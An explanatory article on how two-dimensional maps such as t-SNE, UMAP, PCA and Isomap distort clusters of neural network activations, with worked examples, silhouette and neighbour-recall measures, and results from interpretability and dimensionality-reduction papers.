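# How two-dimensional maps distort clusters in neural network activations

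## What a two-dimensional plot of activations shows

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list of numbers, one for each of its artificial neurons. The list a layer produces for one input is that input's *activation vector*. It may hold a few hundred numbers or many thousands, and it is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension per number. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside networks, want to know which inputs land near each other in this space and whether they fall into groups. People can't see hundreds of dimensions, so researchers compute a *map*, a two-dimensional scatter plot that keeps some of the arrangement of the original points. A plane generally can't preserve all the distances between points in many dimensions, so a map loses some of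 the arrangement, which can make separate groups run together or make gaps appear where there were none.

### One plot from start to finish

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a type built for images, to name the digit in photographs of house numbers. For one plot, they ran 2,000 test images through the network and recorded each image's activation vector from the last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons. This gave them 2,000 points in 512 dimensions. They then mapped the points to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep each point's close neighbours close. They gave t-SNE only the activation vectors, and coloured each point by the digit in its image afterwards.

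The colours in the plot formed islands, and each digit seemed to have two. Rauber and colleagues looked at the images behind the points and found dark digits on light backgrounds in one island and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. They inferred that the network represented the two kinds of image differently, although contrast has no bearing on which digit an image shows. To test this, they converted the images to a form that shows only edges, where both kinds look alike, and repeated the experiment. The double islands disappeared, and accuracy rose by 0.65 percentage points for the convolutional network and by 3.96 points for a simpler one.

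The images and the repeated experiment are good evidence that contrast had shaped the activations, while the map only helped in choosing where to look.

### The usual inference and the three claims inside it

Many plots get no such follow-up. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) plots final-layer activations from three language models of increasing size, coloured by task. It interprets the partial overlap between tasks in the smallest model as "somewhat entangled" representations and the clear gaps in the largest as well-separated ones. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) applies the same reasoning across layers. Inputs in different languages form clusters near the input and the output and mix in between, and the paper infers that the middle layers hold meaning that does not depend on language. *Latent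 Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase "direct visual confirmation" for plots in which confident predictions sit inside clusters and uncertain ones at the boundaries.

The inference is that visible groups are distinct representations and overlapping groups are not. It bundles together three claims, which need different evidence:

- The groups exist in activation space.
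- The groups are far apart there.
- The network uses the difference between them.

A *cluster* here means a set of activation vectors that lie closer to one another than to the vectors outside the set. Whether a cluster exists depends on how much closer they must be, which is a matter of choice. Running a clustering algorithm does not settle this. As Rousseeuw (1987) pointed out in *Silhouettes*, an algorithm set to find k groups will return k groups "whatever the data are like".

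A claim about the distance between clusters is stronger than a claim that the clusters exist, and common two-dimensional maps support it poorly. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, credit t-SNE with excellent local detail but warn that naive use misrepresents the global arrangement. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret distances between clusters in maps that do not preserve those distances.

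A map can show groups that the network cannot yet use, as in an example that Rauber and colleagues present for another purpose. They fed images of handwritten digits to a network with random weights, before any training, and mapped its last hidden layer. On average, 83.78% of a point's six nearest neighbours in the map showed the same digit as the point itself, compared with 89.12% for the raw pixels and 98.36% for the trained network. The untrained network's map had recognisable digit groups because images of the same digit already resemble each other, but the network could not yet classify anything with them. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, classify such plots under association. Researchers can test causal influence more directly by changing something inside a model and observing whether its predictions change. A linear probe, a simple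 classifier trained on the activations, falls between the two, because its success shows that the information is available but not that later layers depend on it.

### False merge and false separation

A map can distort clusters in two opposite ways. In a *false merge*, clusters that are separate in activation space overlap or touch in the map. In a *false separation*, the map shows a gap that is absent, or much weaker, in activation space.

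Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hypothetical layer with three neurons distinguishes true statements from false ones, and records four activation vectors. The map plots the first two numbers of each vector and leaves out the third.

| Statement | Activation vector | Position in the map |
|---|---|---|
| T1: true, about a city | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| T2: true, about an animal | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
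| F1: false, about a city | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 1) |
| F2: false, about an animal | (2, 1, 5) | (2, 1) |

In activation space the true statements form one pair and the false statements another, because the third neuron is at 0 for true statements and at 5 for false ones. On the map, the nearest pairs are T1 with F1 and T2 with F2. The researcher sees two groups, cities and animals, each with a true and a false statement, and concludes that the layer separates statements by topic and carries no information about truth. If the aim was to build a lie detector, the researcher gives up on this layer, even though the third neuron alone would have been enough to build one. A map of four points could easily have kept that neuron, but with hundreds of neurons a flat map has to lose most of the directions in which the points differ.

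Now suppose four other statements differ only in length, and their activation vectors are evenly spaced along a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 3. A second map puts them at 0, 1, 6 and 7. The researcher sees a group of short statements and a group of long ones with a wide gap between them, and starts looking for a mechanism that switches the network from one mode to the other, but no such mechanism exists.

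The second error occurs in practice. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) maps the layers of a language model doing arithmetic with Aligned UMAP, a variant of UMAP (a relative of t-SNE) that penalizes large movements of points between one layer's map and the next. In the late layers, a connected shape seems to break into separate curves. The paper attributes the break to the method, which splits the shape by holding points near the clusters they formed in the early layers.

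### Two measures, worked through on four points

The *silhouette score*, which Rousseeuw introduced, measures how well a point fits its own cluster. Let a(i) be the average distance from point i to the other members of its cluster. For every other cluster, take the average distance from i to its members, and let b(i) be the smallest of these averages. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

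The score runs from −1 to 1. A point's score is near 1 if the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, near 0 if it lies between two clusters, and below 0 if it is closer to another cluster than to its own. A point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The score of a whole data set is the average over its points.

For T1 in activation space, with true and false as the two clusters, a = 2. The distances to F1 and F2 are √26 ≈ 5.10 and √30 ≈ 5.48, so b ≈ 5.29 and s ≈ (5.29 − 2)/5.29 ≈ 0.62. In the map, a is still 2, but the distances to F1 and F2 are only 1 and √5 ≈ 2.24, so b ≈ 1.62 and s ≈ (1.62 − 2)/2 ≈ −0.19. By symmetry the other three points have the same scores, so the false merge in the map lowers s from 0.62 to −0.19 for every point.

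*Neighbour recall* needs no clusters or labels. It is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours in activation space that are still among its k nearest in the map, averaged over all n points:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k(i) \cap M_k(i)|}{k}$$

Here N_k(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of point i in activation space, and M_k(i) is the corresponding set in the map. With k = 1, the nearest neighbour of T1 is T2 in activation space but F1 in the map. None of the four points has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the recall is 0. The percentages that Rauber and colleagues report measure something different, the neighbourhood hit, which compares the colours of neighbours in the map without checking whether they are also neighbours in activation space.

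The evenly spaced statements show why one measure is not enough. If we split them down the middle into two clusters, the average silhouette score is 0.47 in activation space and 0.83 in the map, so the score detects the gap that the map introduced. Neighbour recall with k = 2 misses the gap and is a perfect 1, because stretching the middle of the line left every point with the same two nearest neighbours. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains that methods such as t-SNE try to preserve nearest neighbours and not all distances. Tuning a map by a neighbour score has the same limitation. For each layer of three language models, *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tries ten UMAP settings and keeps the one with the highest trustworthiness, a score that penalises points for being neighbours only in the map. This guards against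 false neighbours, but not against a gap that is too wide.

Silhouette scores can also mislead. Multiplying all distances by a constant leaves the scores unchanged, but adding a constant changes them. If 10 is added to every distance in the first example, the score of T1 in activation space drops from 0.62 to 0.22, though the third neuron still separates true from false perfectly. A row of points with no gap in it can also score 0.47, which is fairly high.

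### What the colours add

The colours in a plot of activations come from labels that the researcher supplies, and the colours can make a reader see groups that the positions do not show. For example, an even cloud of points looks like two groups if its left half is red and its right half is blue.

In one of Rauber and colleagues' maps, each point stood for a neuron instead of an image, and neurons with correlated activity lay close together. Before colouring the points, they saw only some ill-defined clusters. When they coloured each neuron by how well it distinguished the digit 8 from other digits, "a very clear pattern" emerged, with the useful neurons side by side. The pattern is informative, since the same kind of neuron was scattered across the map of the untrained network. But it shows that neighbouring neurons share a property, which does not mean they form a group with a clear boundary.

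When points coloured by label separate on a map, the activations probably carry information about the label, because a method that never receives the labels is unlikely to sort hundreds of points by label otherwise. Rauber and colleagues propose that clear separation between classes implies an easy classification task, while unclear separation does not imply a hard one. They allow for false merges but largely trust the gaps. That trust is reasonable for gaps between labelled classes, but the argument does not cover the width of a gap or a split within a single colour. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) relies on splits within a single colour. In its t-SNE plots of BERT, an early language model, sentences of the "she gave him a book" type sometimes fall into two or more sub-clusters, which the paper interprets as a finer level of linguistic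 organisation. There is no independent label to check the split against, so a false separation would look the same.

### Activation atlases: the map as an interface

Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used the map to explore a network rather than only to illustrate it. They ran one million images through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and recorded one activation vector per image, from a randomly chosen patch. They used UMAP to place the vectors on a plane, divided the plane into a grid, and averaged the vectors in each cell. They then used optimisation to generate an image that would produce each average. The result is a zoomable sheet of small synthetic pictures, with animal heads in one region and text or fruit in others. Each cell is also labelled with the class that its average activation most supports.

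The atlas led to discoveries that the researchers could test. While comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", they noticed a cell that resembled both a shark's mouth and the red stitching of a baseball. They pasted a baseball into a picture of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to great white shark. They tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the network's answer changed to the intended class for about two in five images. This evidence about what the network uses to classify images came from changing the input and did not depend on any gap in the map, so it would hold even if the map were quite distorted.

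Carter and colleagues note that the path across the atlas from water to beach to rocky cliffs exists in the projection, but that nobody knows how such paths run in activation space. The layout can change a great deal with UMAP's settings, and a badly chosen grid can hide features in the averages. False merges are especially harmful in an atlas because if two unlike sets of vectors land in one cell, the picture shows an average that may resemble neither.

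Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, built t-SNE atlases for a network that classifies tissue images. Broad tissue types formed separate regions, while closely related cancers overlapped. They attribute the overlap to real resemblance between the diseases because pathologists also disagreed more about those images. This makes their explanation plausible, but only distances in activation space could rule out the possibility that t-SNE merged separate clusters.

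Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) presents an interactive UMAP map of a large language model. Each point is a feature, a recurring pattern that a second network extracted from the model's activations. Features for formatting marks and repeated phrases sat in small islands away from the main mass, and Goodfire suggested unusually large activations or memorisation by the model as the cause. UMAP may also have widened the gap, and checking the distances before projection could settle whether it did.

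## Why distances in many dimensions do not fit on a plane

A map's distortion comes partly from the method and its settings and partly from the plane itself. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008), which introduced t-SNE, calls the second kind the *crowding problem*. The plane has too little room to place all points at the moderate distances they have in many dimensions.

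The severity of the crowding depends on the number of directions in which the data vary, called their intrinsic dimensions, rather than on the number of neurons in the layer. If the activation vectors of a 512-neuron layer all lay on a gently curved sheet, a map could flatten the sheet and keep the short distances almost exactly. Van der Maaten and Hinton wrote that the handwritten digit images in their experiments had roughly ten intrinsic dimensions, and they used ten for their argument.

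### Room runs out with distance

In m dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the m-th power of its radius. If two balls of radius r and 2r are centered on the same data point, the larger has 2^m times the volume of the smaller. The shell between them therefore has 2^m − 1 times the volume of the smaller ball, which is 3 times in a plane and 1,023 times in ten dimensions.

Suppose the data fill the ten-dimensional region evenly and 10 points lie within r of the chosen point. About 10,230 points then lie between r and 2r. If a map keeps the 10 near points inside a disc of radius r, the ring between r and 2r has room for only about 30 points at the same spacing.

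The map could push the farther points outward. To give each of the 10,240 points as much room as the near ones have, it would need a disc with 1,024 times the area, and so 32 times the radius. A point that was twice as far away as the near ones would then be up to 32 times as far away on the map.

| Intrinsic dimensions | Volume of the shell from r to 2r, relative to the inner ball | Map radius needed to keep the spacing |
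|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2r |
| 3 | 7 | 2.8r |
| 5 | 31 | 5.7r |
| 10 | 1,023 | 32r |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,024r |

Alternatively, the map could keep the moderately distant points within 2r, where they would be 341 times as dense as the near ones. Points that were far from one another would then end up side by side. The shortage of room can therefore cause false separation when the map pushes points outward, or false merges when it packs them inward. Pushing points outward also works for only one chosen point at a time, because every other point has thousands of moderately distant points of its own, and no layout can spread them all out at once.

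Van der Maaten and Hinton described how this shortage of room affects SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE. SNE moves the points of a map as if a spring connected every pair. When the map shows short distances correctly, most of the moderately distant points are too far apart, and the springs between them pull very slightly. Together, these many weak pulls crush the points into the middle of the map and prevent gaps from forming between natural clusters. The same thing happens in Sammon mapping, an older method that also concentrates on short distances. t-SNE counters the pull with a heavy-tailed similarity curve, which lets moderate distances become much larger on the map.

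The figure of 1,023 is an idealisation, because real activations do not fill a region evenly and clustered data leave much of the shell empty. But clusters also run short of room on a plane.

### Equal distances

On a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. In three dimensions, four points can be equidistant, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and in general m dimensions allow m + 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton give the example of ten dimensions, where 11 points can be mutually equidistant and no flat map can preserve those equal distances.

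How uneven must the map be? Call the smallest distance on it 1 and the largest D. Discs of diameter 1 around the 11 points do not overlap, and together they fit in a region at most D + 1 across. No region of that width has more area than a disc of diameter D + 1, so

$$11 \le (D+1)^2, \qquad D \ge \sqrt{11} - 1 \approx 2.3.$$

Any flat map of 11 equidistant points therefore shows some pair at least 2.3 times as far apart as another. The same limit applies to cluster centres, so if a network kept ten classes equally far apart, every flat map would put some pair at least 2.2 times as far apart as another, and a reader could easily take the closer pair to be more alike.

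### Ten clusters on a ring

Clusters also have width, which makes them harder to fit on a plane. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) gives an example of 5,000 points from ten Gaussian clusters, round clouds that are densest in the middle, in ten dimensions. Each cluster's centre lies about 3.95 along its own axis, so any two centres are 5.59 apart. If the points in a cluster have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the clusters are well separated, because a boundary halfway between two centres is 2.8 standard deviations from each and only about 0.3% of a cluster's points fall on the wrong side of it.

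Coda and colleagues flattened each cluster on its own. They then slid, turned and flipped the flat clusters, without changing their shapes, until the distances between points in different clusters matched the original distances as well as possible. The clusters settled into a ring of radius 4.40, and their average diameter was 7.32. The number of clusters that fit side by side around such a ring is roughly its circumference divided by that diameter:

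$$\frac{2\pi \times 4.40}{7.32} \approx 3.8$$

The plane had room for about four of the ten clusters, so they overlapped. The procedure had already found the clusters, and the false merge came from fitting the distances between them onto the plane.

The estimate is rough, because a few outlying points can make a cluster's diameter large. With a standard deviation of 1, a disc of diameter 4 holds about 86% of a flat cluster, but the ring has room for only about seven such discs, so the dense parts of the ten clusters overlap too. The distances between clusters are also distorted. If the ten centres were evenly spaced around the ring, neighbouring centres would be 2.7 apart and opposite ones 8.8, although every pair was 5.59 apart in the data. Coda and colleagues remove nearly all of the overlap by stretching the distances between clusters.

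### A weaker aim: keeping neighbours

These arguments concern distances, but a defender of t-SNE or UMAP can reply that such methods aim only to keep neighbours together. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) asked how many dimensions this weaker aim requires.

They start from a graph that links every pair of neighbouring points. A map preserves the graph, in their definition, if there is some threshold distance r such that

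- neighbours are less than r apart on the map, and
- non-neighbours are at least αr apart.

A larger α makes the requirement stricter. With α = 1, a reader could recover the whole graph by linking every two points on the map that are less than r apart. With α below 1, some non-neighbours may also be less than r apart. Almost no graph can meet the requirement with α at 2 or above, because two non-neighbours that share a neighbour are each less than r from it, and so less than 2r from each other. Non-neighbours can be any distance apart beyond αr, so a map can distort long distances badly and still meet the requirement.

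When α = 1, a plane cannot preserve the neighbour relations of some sets of seven points. Suppose one point, the hub, is a neighbour of the other six, but no two of those six are neighbours. The six must all lie within r of the hub and more than r from one another. Any two of them form a triangle with the hub whose longest side is opposite the hub, so the angle at the hub is more than 60°. On a plane, the six angles between adjacent points around the hub would then add up to more than 360°, which is impossible. In three dimensions the six points fit if they are placed at distance r from the hub, in the positive and negative directions of three perpendicular axes.

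Snoeck and colleagues extended this kind of packing argument to graphs in general. They measure a space by its doubling dimension, the smallest whole number d such that 2^d balls of half the radius can cover any ball. The doubling dimension of a plane is 3, since four half-size discs are too few to cover a disc and eight are enough. For more than 82 points, all but a share of at most 2^(−n/5) of the graphs on n points need a space with

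$$\text{dimension} \ge \frac{\log n - 2\log 2}{2\log(8/\alpha)}.$$

This holds for every metric space, including curved ones. The bound grows with the logarithm of n, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for ever larger graphs of this kind. In almost every graph, any two points are neighbours or share a neighbour, which confines the whole map to a width of 2r. But no more than about 2√n points can all be neighbours of one another, so the points must form many small clumps, and a low-dimensional space cannot fit that many within a width of 2r.

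Exact recovery in ordinary Euclidean space is far more demanding. With α = 1, all but a share of 2^(−n) of graphs on n points need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, a minimum that grows linearly with n. The proof compares the number of possible graphs with the number that a layout can produce. Among 34 points there are 561 pairs, and each pair may or may not be neighbours, so there are 2^561 possible graphs. A flat layout of 34 points has only 68 coordinates. Whether two points are closer than r depends on the sign of a quadratic expression in those coordinates, and a 1968 theorem by Hugh Warren limits how many sign patterns such expressions can produce. For 34 points on a plane the limit is about 2^509, so a plane can show fewer than one in 2^51 of the graphs exactly.

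### How far the theorems reach

The two bounds rule out a plane at very different numbers of points. The Euclidean bound exceeds two dimensions at 34 points. With α = 1, the logarithmic bound simplifies to (log₂ n − 2)/6, which exceeds 3, the doubling dimension of the plane, only above 2^20 points, or about a million. Many plots of activations are much smaller (the house-number map of Rauber and colleagues had 2,000 points), so this bound does not rule out a plane for them.

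Both bounds, however, describe almost all graphs, and in a typical graph each point is a neighbour of about half of the others, as if a coin toss had decided every pair. A nearest-neighbour graph of activation vectors usually links each point to only 10 or 30 others out of thousands. Its links also follow the geometry of the data, so two neighbours of the same point are often neighbours of each other. The bounds may therefore fail for every graph built from a trained network's activations, even though they hold for almost all graphs.

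Snoeck and colleagues also study regular graphs, in which every point has exactly k neighbours. These are closer to the graphs used in practice. A bound that grows almost as fast as log n still applies to nearly all of them, but with k = 10 and α = 1 it exceeds 3 only above roughly 50 million points. The linear bound does not apply, because any regular graph can be recovered exactly in a number of Euclidean dimensions proportional to k² log n. That number is far above two, so this result does not show that a plane is enough.

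Clusters might be expected to make the task easier, and Snoeck and colleagues tested this with graphs that have clusters built in. They divide n points into K clusters, link two points in the same cluster with probability p, and link two points in different clusters with a lower or equal probability q. For clusters of equal size, the required dimension is, with high probability, at least

$$\frac{(1-\xi)\log n + \xi\log(K/2)}{\log(8/\alpha)}, \qquad \xi = p + q - pq.$$

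(The printed theorem defines ξ as p − q + pq, but the proof establishes the bound with p + q − pq.) Unless p is 1, the bound still grows with log n. When p is 1, all points in a cluster are neighbours, and the bound depends on the number of clusters instead. If α is also 1, the bound exceeds 3 only when there are more than 1,024 clusters. If α is above 1, which requires a clear margin between neighbours and non-neighbours, a separate result gives a bound that grows with log n even when p is 1.

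The clusters in this theorem are not well separated in the usual sense, so it does not prove that a plane cannot show well-separated clusters. The proof requires q to be large enough that any two points, even in different clusters, are likely to share a neighbour. Snoeck and colleagues show that if there are no links between clusters and all points within each cluster are neighbours, the graph fits on a line, with one position for each cluster. In the theorem's case, a plane cannot reproduce exactly which points of one cluster are neighbours of which points in another. They also distinguish local neighbourhoods from overall cluster structure, and note that their theorems do not conflict with earlier proofs that t-SNE can show well-clustered data faithfully.

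The theorems also count a map as a failure if it misplaces even one pair. The share of neighbourhoods that a map of fixed dimension can keep matters more to someone reading a plot, but Snoeck and colleagues leave that question open.

### Neighbours lost and clusters kept

Han, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Differential rank preservation manifold learning*, measured how many neighbours remain neighbours in maps of features from trained networks. They also proved a version of the hub argument that applies directly to nearest-neighbour graphs. On a plane, a point can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most 7k others. This is because the plane around the point can be divided into seven equal wedges, each narrower than 60°. Within a wedge, any point beyond the k closest to the centre is nearer to each of those k than to the centre, so at most k points per wedge can have the centre among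 their k nearest neighbours.

In many dimensions a hub can exceed this limit, and no flat map can keep the links beyond it. Han and colleagues counted these excess links and measured neighbour recall, both for k = 10. Three of their data sets, each with about 60,000 points, consist of neural network features, taken from ResNet-18 for photographs, BERT for news texts, and wav2vec 2.0 for spoken words.

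| Network features | Links that exceed the hub limit | Neighbour recall, t-SNE | Neighbour recall, UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.24% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| BERT, news texts (AG News) | 0.79% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0, spoken words (Speech Commands) | 0.10% | 30.8% | 5.3% |

Hubs rule out at most about 3% of the links, yet t-SNE loses between about 65% and 79% of them. A variant of t-SNE that Han and colleagues designed to keep neighbours in their original order does only slightly better, with 21.5% recall on the photographs. They conclude that hubs are not what restricts these maps, and that how much order survives depends on the method and the layout it reaches. They are right about hubs, but a plane can restrict a map in other ways, so a limit that allows 97% recall does not show that any flat map could achieve it. We do not know how much of the loss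 a better method could recover.

A map can lose most of each point's nearest neighbours and still keep the clusters. Coda and colleagues measured recall for the 30 nearest neighbours on their ten Gaussian clusters of about 500 points each. A map that kept every cluster together but randomly shuffled the points inside it would have a recall of only about 6%, because each point's 30 neighbours on the map would be a random draw from the roughly 499 other points in its cluster. t-SNE reached 33% on these data and showed the clusters apart.

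The results for the photographs were similar. Han and colleagues took a fifth of the points on each map and checked whether the nearest of the remaining points belonged to the same class. It did for 80% of them with t-SNE and 72% with UMAP, although UMAP had kept fewer than 4% of the ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 10%, since there are ten classes. The maps kept much of the grouping while replacing nearly all of the individual neighbours, though this evidence is indirect because a class need not form a single cluster.

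Low recall therefore does not show whether clusters have merged. PCA, which projects points onto the two directions in which they vary most, had a recall of 5% on the Gaussian data. This was almost the same as the recall of the imaginary map with perfect clusters and shuffled points, but in the PCA map the clusters lay on top of one another.

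## How PCA and Isomap make separate clusters overlap

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects activation vectors onto the plane in which they are most spread out. Isomap first replaces straight-line distances with distances along the data, then applies a similar projection. When many clusters are about equally far apart, any plane captures only a small part of the spread between them, so both methods place some clusters on top of others.

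### PCA on four points

PCA has four steps:

1. Subtract the average activation vector from every vector, which centres the cloud on zero.
2. Find the direction in which the points have the largest variance, meaning the average squared distance from the centre.
3. Among the directions at right angles to that one, find the one with the largest variance.
4. Plot each point's position along these two directions.

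Software finds all of PCA's directions at once from the covariance matrix, which lists how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes* explains that the directions are the eigenvectors of this matrix, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction.

The earlier map of two true and two false statements merged the true statements with the false ones because it left out the third neuron, which PCA would have kept. After centring, T1 is at (−1, −0.5, −2.5) and F2 is at (1, 0.5, 2.5). The direction of largest variance combines the second and third neurons. The variance along it is 6.5, and the true and false statements are 5.1 apart. The other axis is the first neuron, with a variance of 1. The points don't vary in any other direction, so the PCA map preserves every distance exactly.

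### Classical scaling: the same map from distances

Classical scaling, also called classical multidimensional scaling, needs only a table of distances. Square each distance to get a matrix S, and then compute

$$B = -\tfrac{1}{2}HSH, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}.$$

Multiplying by H on both sides makes every row and column average zero. If the distances are straight-line distances, B holds the inner products of the centred vectors. The map's two coordinates are the top two eigenvectors of B, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

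For the four statements, the squared distances from T1 are 0, 4, 26 and 30, which average 15. Every other row has the same average, so each entry of B is (15 − S)/2, and the row for T1 is 7.5, 5.5, −5.5 and −7.5. The two largest eigenvalues are 26 and 4, which are the PCA variances multiplied by the number of points. The map is the same as before. In *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) note that the two methods are equivalent whenever the distances are Euclidean.

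### Ten clusters at equal distances

Suppose the centres of k clusters are all a distance D apart. Every entry of S is then D², except for zeros on the diagonal, and the formula gives

$$B = \frac{D^2}{2}H.$$

The matrix H has k − 1 eigenvalues equal to 1 and a single eigenvalue of 0. The centres therefore vary equally in k − 1 directions, and a map with two axes keeps a share 2/(k − 1) of the variance between them. Squared distances shrink by the same factor on average, so the root-mean-square distance between centres (the square root of the average squared distance) falls from D to

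$$D\sqrt{\frac{2}{k-1}}.$$

The clusters do not get narrower when the distance between their centres shrinks. If each cluster is a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, it still has a standard deviation of 1 along both axes of the map. The table shows what happens to centres that start 6 standard deviations apart.

| Clusters | Variance between centres that the map keeps | Root-mean-square distance between centres on the map |
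|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 4.2 |
| 10 | 22% | 2.8 |
| 50 | 4% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.9 |

When two centres are 6 standard deviations apart, a boundary halfway between them leaves about 0.1% of each cloud on the wrong side. At 2.8 standard deviations, this rises to about 8%, and many pairs end up closer than that. If the ten centres fell evenly around a ring, its radius would be 1.9 and neighbouring centres would be only 1.2 apart, leaving more than a quarter of each cloud on the wrong side of its boundary with a neighbour.

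Because the k − 1 directions have equal variance, random variation in the sample determines which two PCA selects. Running the same network on a second sample of inputs could make different clusters overlap.

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) uses data of this kind as an example of where linear methods "spectacularly fail". Li and Mossel drew 100 points around each of ten equidistant centres, 7.1 standard deviations apart. By the formula, PCA reduces this distance to 3.3. For the ten Gaussian clusters of Coda and colleagues, the distance falls from 5.59 to 2.6, which fits the overlap in their PCA map.

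### Do trained networks produce such clusters?

Some image classifiers come close to this arrangement. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of network on seven image data sets and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last layer before the classifier, the distances between the classes' average activation vectors became more nearly equal.

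The clusters also became tighter, which reduces the overlap. For the centres of ten classes to end up a root-mean-square distance of 6 standard deviations apart on the map, they must be about 13 apart in activation space, which a network may reach if it trains for long enough. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the centres would have to be about 134 standard deviations apart. Papyan and colleagues measured the activations of training images, and new images may well form wider clusters.

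The exact calculation applies less well to the tokens that a language model predicts. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) points out that a layer with *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* + 1 perfectly equidistant classes, and language models usually have more tokens than that. If a researcher plots only ten topics or ten tasks, their clusters could still be nearly equidistant in that layer.

For round clusters of equal width, two PCA axes keep the smallest share of the variance between centres when the centres are all equally far apart. But the variance that PCA keeps may be irrelevant to the researcher's question. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two features of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs. In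 its second-to-last layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for only about 5%. The top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no clear trace of the hard one.

That overlap was a false merge, because the network's final step was a linear classifier on this layer, so a flat boundary in activation space separated the two values of the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues attribute part of the imbalance to the order in which the network learned the features, since the imbalance shrank when they trained the network on the hard feature first. They report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks.

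Researchers often report the share of variance that a PCA map keeps. A low share is a useful warning, but a high share is only weak reassurance. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes* says that two components often capture over 95% of the variance. The remaining 5% is about as much variance as the hard feature had.

### Isomap: distances along the data

Tenenbaum and colleagues designed Isomap for data on a curved surface. Their standard example is the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. Two points on neighbouring turns of the spiral are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet, and PCA has access only to the straight line. Isomap estimates the distance along the sheet, called the geodesic distance, in three steps:

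1. Link each point to its K nearest neighbours, or to all points within a radius ε. This gives the nearest-neighbour graph, in which each link is as long as the straight line between its ends.
2. For every pair of points, find the shortest path through the graph and add up the lengths of its links.
3. Apply classical scaling to the path lengths.

If the points fill a convex region of a flat sheet, one without holes or notches, the Isomap map approaches the sheet's true layout as the number of points grows, even when the sheet is folded or curled.

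Isomap's use of path lengths improves maps of curved surfaces, but it doesn't make room for more clusters. The derivation for equidistant clusters used only a table of distances, so it also applies to path lengths. If ten centres are equally far apart along the graph, they still vary equally in nine directions, and classical scaling keeps only two of those directions. Paths are never shorter than straight lines, so Isomap can increase the distances between clusters, but it can also increase the distances within them, and the overlap depends on the ratio of the two.

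### One stray link

If a single link in Isomap's nearest-neighbour graph joins two clusters that should be far apart, it can shorten the path from any point in one cluster to any point in the other. With 500 points in each cluster, one link can shorten 250,000 distances.

Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, demonstrated the problem on a Swiss roll of 1,000 points. They kept the neighbourhood radius of 5 that had worked on the clean data and added noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the roll's smallest dimension. The noise created links between turns of the spiral and badly folded the map. They argued that choosing the right neighbourhood size requires already knowing the shape of the data, which Isomap is supposed to find.

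Tenenbaum and colleagues replied that Isomap handled the same noise well with a slightly smaller radius, between 4.3 and 4.6. To choose the radius without knowing the shape, they proposed trying a range of values and plotting how badly the map fits the path lengths and how many points fall outside the largest connected part of the graph. For the noisy roll, both quantities were low at radii between 3.5 and 4.6.

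The reply is convincing for a single, evenly covered sheet. Clusters are harder to handle because, as *Isometric Multi-Manifolds Learning* (2009) explains, a neighbourhood size that suits the inside of each cluster may leave the clusters unconnected. A larger size that connects them may also create links that cut across the curves Isomap is meant to follow. Coda and colleagues had to link each point to 200 others, in a data set of 1,000 points, before the graph connected three simple shapes. Noise makes it even harder to choose a size, and *EmbedOR* (2025) describes links between points in different clusters as a feature of almost all real-world data.

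### When the graph falls apart

If the clusters are well separated and the neighbourhoods are small, no path in Isomap's neighbourhood graph connects the clusters, so the distance between them is undefined. The software then has to supply a distance some other way or leave points out.

The original procedure maps only the largest connected part of the graph. Any cluster outside it disappears from the plot.

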